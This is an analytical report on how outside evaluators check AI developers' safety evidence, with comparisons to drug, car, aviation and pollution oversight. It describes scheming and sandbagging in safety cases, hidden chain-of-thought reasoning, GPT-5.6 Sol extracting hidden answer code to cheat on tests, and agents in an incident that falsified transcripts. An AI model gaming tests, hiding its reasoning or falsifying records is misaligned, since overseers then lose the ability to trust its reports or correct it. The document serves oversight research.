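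Letting developers see the tests may also have benefits. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. An evaluator could also finish its private tests before discussing them with the developer, though it would need new questions for the next model.

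### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful. According to Bucknall and colleagues, training an advanced model costs tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who obtained the weights could use the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Tlaie and Farrell warn that hostile states and others could exploit remote evaluations to steal or manipulate a model.

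Casper and colleagues answer these concerns with technical, physical and legal safeguards that let evaluators study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators could run their analyses remotely, or develop them on a mock version of the model and submit them to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, bound by confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures would make the risk of leaks comparable to risks that developers already accept. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

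This is persuasive about the overall risk, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing remote access that is flexible and secure enough is an open research problem. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests, because an evaluator might be able to reconstruct weights from other internal values. They are also unsure whether companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as effectively as they do employees.

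Working on site seems practical, since METR's embedded team now works in Anthropic's offices. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had considered this the best format but not yet feasible. The arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets well, but evaluators who use a company's hardware in its offices will find it hard to keep their own methods private. The mock-model approach has a similar drawback, because in the version Bucknall and colleagues describe, the developer has to read and approve all the evaluator's code.

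At present, the developer can usually decide how to resolve such conflicts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation. They also warn that a badly designed legal requirement could give evaluators too much power and endanger the security of the models.

The security objection is strong against giving an outside group its own copy of the weights, and weaker against letting that group analyse them on the developer's servers. It is very weak against sharing an arbitrary identifier for each model version, a cryptographic commitment that doesn't reveal the weights, or a count of how many times the developer ran a test. None of these would help a competitor much, and an evaluator needs them to know what it has tested and how much it has not seen.

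## What have outside reviewers been able to establish from AI developers' evidence?

Outside reviewers have worked with very different amounts of data from developers. Some had only a published paper, while others read unredacted reports or worked in a developer's offices. Reviewers with more access could confirm more facts, but they usually faced limits on what they could publish. As a result, the reviews based on the most evidence are often the hardest for others to check.

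### A safety case reviewed from public documents

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind reported tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

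*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using published documents. Its six reviewers came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

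Many of the reviewers' objections concerned scope. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm, but its paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Android and Gmail. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the case in deciding to deploy the model or had published it only as research. DeepMind expected the case to hold for successors within four months, although its engineers would be working in the meantime on planning and other useful skills that also make a model better at stealth.

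The argument's logic also had gaps. DeepMind did not always explain why a piece of evidence supported the claim above it. It listed several doubts about its own argument, but did not estimate the risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers' most interesting objection was to DeepMind's theoretical assumption that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues replied with two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight Capital's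 loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and we can't infer from either accident how often a deliberate saboteur would get past the same controls. But the CrowdStrike failure alone casts doubt on the assumption, which DeepMind had supported with little more than an analogy.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's test results to be moderately good evidence that the model did poorly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

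In aviation, rail or nuclear energy, a safety case comes with engineering documents that show how the developer looked for dangers. The reviewers did not have the following:

- a definition of the system, including whether it covered the tools and software around the model
- a structured record of hazards, with their causes and severity
- targets for reducing risk, and a rating of how critical the system was
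- links between each safety requirement and the test meant to confirm it
- an estimate of the risk left after all safeguards

DeepMind may have some of these documents, and the reviewers said only that they had not seen them.

These objections test DeepMind's argument, not the data behind it. The reviewers could raise all of them while assuming that DeepMind had reported its results accurately. They did not re-run the tests, although DeepMind had released them for others to use. Anyone can check the objections by reading the same paper, but the review gives no reason to believe or disbelieve the scores. A safety case can fail because accurate scores don't support its conclusion, or because the developer left out the runs in which the model succeeded, however sound the argument.

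Barrett and colleagues describe their work as a first response to the safety case and report no change to the case as a result. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. They applied the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the paper as research. They could not tell from public documents whether it did.

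### Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much more evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a draft critique by one of its teams and sample data from its alignment tests. It also shared the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

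METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its assessment would depend, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model trying to perform badly in tests. Anthropic answered every item, though METR could not publish the answers. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. This is weak evidence, because even if a third of the employees who knew the subject would have contradicted Anthropic's answers, a single interview would have had a two in three chance of missing the disagreement.

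METR asked for more detail in five areas.

| METR's question | What Anthropic provided | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate are the systems that monitor the model? | Evidence of checks | METR considered running its own test, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because its examples did not match the behaviour being monitored |
| What happened with a "deceptive" persona in early versions of the model? | Evidence about the persona and the remedies | METR could assess the evidence it received |
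| How much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models? | Its method and, later, more details | METR could not directly verify the estimates |
| Did training put pressure on the model's chain of thought? | First an answer that the pressure was negligible, then a correction | The first answer may have been wrong |
| Had any employee blown the whistle about the report? | A statement that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage | METR had only the company's statement |

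METR's question about training pressure had the clearest effect. A model penalised for reasoning openly about misconduct may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct, and METR had assumed there was little such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. An evaluator that simply trusted Anthropic's good intentions, or was satisfied with a completed checklist, would have accepted it. METR's question led Anthropic to find the error, but Anthropic still had to be willing to look for an unwelcome answer and share it.

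The estimates of computing power helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models, but METR could not confirm them. The public could not see them either, although METR counted them among the only redacted information that was material to its assessment.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might in theory pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing anything suspicious in its chain of thought. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR also advised Anthropic to do more to collect incidents and share them with reviewers, since the reliability of a claim to have found no worrying incidents depends on how thorough the search was. A confidentiality agreement allowed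 Anthropic to review the text before publication, and it made no changes.

METR (2026) examined two versions of an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found the evidence generally clear but suggested that more analysis would help in places.

In May METR reviewed the risk that a model could automate AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which anticipated the changes. METR promised another review if the final wording altered its opinion. For the update, METR could also draw on material from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report that review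 covered, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about what the same evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. METR did the review as part of a larger project at Anthropic, which had given it a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. The disagreement matters because a company is supposed to start acting differently when it crosses a threshold, and the company itself decides whether it has. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, had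 the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

In all these reviews, METR started from a case Anthropic had written. A reviewer in that position can quite reliably find a weak step in the argument, but is less likely to notice a danger that Anthropic left out, unless the reviewer already knows what to ask about.

### Investigating an incident at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) started from an event, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, rather than an argument. It describes the investigators' terms of access in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

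On 29 July the outside reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the later part of an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The Decoder reports that METR had previously called for more than this. It wanted independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

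The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to make up for gaps in the data, and each visit led them to expand and revise their report considerably. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that played a different part in the events. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

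The investigators then tested whether this set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from a copy of the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The message board copy and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had to remove matching entries from both to hide an agent's part in the events from this test.

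The investigators had to accept other things on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign to the contrary. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, so some of the data were unreliable even if OpenAI had passed them on faithfully.

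Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI for their analysis tools. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI. They caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was supposed to assess. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

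OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. According to a statement at the top of their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The investigators also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to more general comments from OpenAI. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, by contrast, METR said that it had not changed its tone or conclusions because of the company's publication review. Readers cannot tell from the final text whether OpenAI's feedback led the investigators to remove mistakes or criticism.

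Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own technical report at the same time. That report drew partly on the outside investigation, but the investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims. They called their work an excellent precedent, and they obtained far more than a summary from the company. Still, the public learned much more about what the agents had done than about whether OpenAI's precautions had been adequate, the question on which OpenAI had the most to lose.

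### One set of results, three scores

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by producing its own data. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not describe how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

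GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way, and its estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
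|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

People with the same complete logs can agree on what happened in each attempt and still report different results, depending on how they count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. Excluding the four attempts with cheating leaves three successes out of six, which puts the horizon at 20 hours.

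A company that wants to know whether it can delegate honest work to a model should count a stolen answer as a failure, because the model has not done the task. But finding hidden source code can take considerable skill, so someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored its instructions might reasonably count the same attempt as a success. Leaving such attempts out avoids the choice but discards data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would have had no data left for several of the long tasks it learns most from.

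The choice of rule also affects the developer's interests. A high figure helps the developer sell a model as capable, while a low one helps it show that the model is below a danger threshold. The standard rule gave the lowest figure here, but METR had adopted it before this test, so nobody can reasonably suspect METR of choosing it to suit the result. A rule fixed in advance may still not suit every purpose, and an evaluator whose interests differ from the developer's may need to publish the results under all the plausible rules, as METR did.

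METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

METR also relied on OpenAI for access to the model, including raw chains of thought and a "railfree" version, and for answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had cheated or hidden misconduct. METR found this reassuring, since a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR added that if later models seemed better behaved, it might worry that they had only learned to avoid detection. An evaluator could not settle that by testing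 a model before release, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

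METR has since changed its tasks. On 20 November it published new measurements of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these models' abilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Tasks like this are harder to solve by exploiting an automatic scorer, but their scores depend on the graders' opinions.

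### How much of its research does Claude lead?

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It used a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

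Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based this figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate work done by AI is risky.

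Outsiders don't have the records or the ratings, but they can estimate how sensitive the figure is to error. The boundary between close direction and supervision is blurred, and a lenient rater might place a tenth of the level 3 work at level 4. If 90% of the work is at these two levels, the true share that Claude leads would then be about 19% instead of 26%. A constant error of this size could not easily explain the whole increase since February, because the same leniency would have produced a figure above 1% then, unless less than a tenth of the work was at level 3. But the error may not have been constant, especially if Anthropic used different models or records for the two dates.

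It is unclear whether Anthropic would prefer the figure to be too high or too low. A high figure promotes Claude and supports the company's argument that the industry should slow down, but it could also alarm regulators or suggest that Anthropic is close to a threshold in its own safety policy. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the company's bias simply by lowering the number.

Anthropic said its embedded evaluators would also monitor key metrics, but by late November no outside evaluator appeared to have published a check of the 26% figure.

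METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions. This evidence is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the work under supervision, but it would also be consistent with Claude leading 10% or 40%.

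METR also found that employees' impressions can be a poor measure of a company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a company faster to the same degree. For example, if half of a project's time goes on training runs that AI cannot shorten, doing everything else 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. For the same reason, the share of tasks that Claude leads is a limited guide to the pace of research.

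Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

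Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that METR had been completely independent and that many of its conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible and would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic redacted for safety and how much for commercial reasons. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

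There is some reason to think that METR based its conclusion on the evidence rather than on sympathy with Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. He also quotes Cotra, who said that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to volunteer this.

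Access to unreleased models affected METR's result. Anthropic had previously reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. The benchmark estimate in METR's assessment rose to 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, once it included newer, unreleased models, so METR could not have obtained that figure by testing released products. But Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores for those models, and the index that combined them was Anthropic's own version of one by Epoch AI. After eleven weeks of work, METR's headline number still depended on the developer's data.

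## What happened in other industries when overseers relied on firms' own data?

Regulators of drugs, cars, aircraft and factories have relied on companies' own data for decades, long enough for outsiders to discover some of the problems the data hid. The four cases below are well known because something went wrong and someone discovered it, so they cannot show how often companies mislead their overseers, but they show how it happens and what helped afterwards.

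### Antidepressant trials missing from the journals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. It must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use as evidence and state beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It then submits the results, calculated by those methods, along with raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. Doctors learn about the same trials mainly from medical journals, which print only what companies and researchers submit and editors accept.

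*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. The FDA approved the drugs between 1987 and 2004, and its reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one.

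| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive in print. In the trials behind the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the result that the company had named in advance as the main one was not statistically significant. Nine of these articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

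The journal articles also overstated how well the drugs worked. Averaged over all the trials in the FDA's files, patients on a drug did better than those on a placebo by 0.31 standard deviations. The difference was 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third larger. Every drug still beat the placebo when the researchers combined its trials, so doctors were overestimating a real benefit.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The FDA got a truer picture than doctors did because it had better information. Shared goals are unlikely to explain the difference, because the companies had at least as much reason to impress the FDA. The FDA had a list of trials that companies had registered before they knew the results, so they could not register only the successes, and the FDA could see when a result was missing. Companies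 had also stated each trial's methods in advance, so the FDA could tell if one later presented a different result as the main one. Doctors had no such list, so they could not hold a missing trial against a company, as the theory of selective disclosure predicts.

Registration has since become public. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress made it a legal duty to register trials and report their results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, checked whether reporting had improved, using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had faithfully reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's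 slightly different count. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. Journals had faithfully reported every trial of the two newest drugs, but five unfavourable trials of another drug, vilazodone, went unpublished.

Four drugs are a small sample, and lawsuits and bad publicity may have changed companies' behaviour as much as the new rules did. Still, the follow-up suggests that some rules had more force than others. The rate of registration rose by 73% within five months in 2005, after the editors made it a condition of publication, but the government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected.

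Outsiders who relied on the FDA for trial data also received incomplete records. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* drew on a request to the agency for everything it could release on the trials of six antidepressants. The files did not give the average improvement for nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the missing averages on a manufacturer's website.

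### Cars that ran cleanly only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests, so a register of tests would not have exposed the company. Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify that the car meets pollution limits, and it must later test cars already in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tests a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) points out in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither the manufacturers' tests nor the EPA's revealed a problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars. European governments, which rely more on their own tests before a car goes on sale, had not noticed a problem either.

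The discovery came from a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit group, had heard that some European diesel cars passed their tests but polluted heavily in everyday driving. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides from West Virginia University (2019).

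*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it over set routes in California. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The two Volkswagens also went through the official test cycle on rollers at California's certification laboratory. The table shows their average emissions of nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

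| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

On the road, the two Volkswagens emitted roughly 20 to 70 times as much as they did in the laboratory. The engineers could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars had reported a fault. When the team ran its portable instruments alongside the laboratory's, their nitrogen oxide readings differed by less than a fifth. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have made the readings lower than in the laboratory, if anything, because emissions are usually highest just after a cold start.

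Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject its cleaning fluid sparingly so that drivers had to refill it less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. The BMW exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain road but came close to it elsewhere, which showed that a diesel car could be fairly clean in ordinary driving.

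Volkswagen at first told regulators that a software problem was to blame and that a voluntary recall would fix it. According to the California Air Resources Board's announcement *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, that the cars contained "defeat devices". This software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. It switched the emission controls fully on during tests and reduced them in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016.

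The EPA ran some tests itself rather than relying entirely on what Volkswagen reported. But its laboratory followed the same published procedure, so the software could detect those tests too. Even an overseer that tests a product with its own equipment and staff can end up learning only how the product behaves during tests.

The threat of penalties had not deterred Volkswagen either. Yacobucci lists defeat-device cases going back to the 1970s, including one against Volkswagen in 1973. In 1998 Honda agreed to pay $267 million. In January 2017 Volkswagen accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, but by then it had sold the cars for years.

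The EPA responded by testing cars in ways that their software could not anticipate. A week after accusing Volkswagen, it told manufacturers that it would add screening for defeat devices. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed emission-control software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles and credited the expanded tests with revealing the problem. This is decent evidence that the tests could detect hidden software, though it does not show how much they missed.

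### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much closer contact with Boeing than the EPA had with Volkswagen. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check that a design meets the safety rules. Boeing paid these employees, known as authorised representatives, but in this role they acted for the FAA.

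The larger engines on Boeing's 737 MAX made it handle differently from earlier 737s in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

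The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the US Transportation Department's inspector general found in a 2020 review that Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA's engineers did not examine it closely. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need, told the inspector general that they had not known.

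In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, of fraud.

A 2020 investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a more direct omission. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the committee, four authorised representatives knew about the result and none told the FAA.

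The representatives had formal duties to the FAA, which could inspect their work, so delegation never rested on trust alone. The FAA delegated partly because it lacked the staff and specialised knowledge to do everything itself. But it also relied on engineers on Boeing's payroll to tell it what it needed to know, even when that would hurt Boeing. It was easier to trust them to do this because no aircraft manufacturer wants its products to crash.

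Boeing could sincerely want to avoid crashes and still benefit if the FAA thought MCAS was a minor change. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the new one without simulator training. The committee found that Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. An engineer who stressed how powerful MCAS had become would have put that promise at risk. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

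Trust based on information and trust based on shared goals both failed here. The FAA knew too little about one component, and it had left much of the checking to employees of Boeing, which gained from the FAA's ignorance. Boeing settled afterwards, in 2021, for more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million.

The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event. That December, Congress passed a law to fix how the FAA oversaw manufacturers. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA a say in who may act as its representative. It also barred the agency from delegating the approval of critical features until it had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would react.

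There is less evidence that the second repair has worked. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts had been missing, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work in which its staff had removed the panel. The fault was in manufacturing, so the case does not directly test the certification rules, but a duty to disclose records cannot help an overseer if nobody made the record.

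### Auditors whom the factories paid

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories likely to cause heavy pollution to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors were nominally independent, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with this system. It covered 473 factories, which the researchers divided at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other, they changed several things at once:

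- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent institutions measured a random sample of the same chimneys again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

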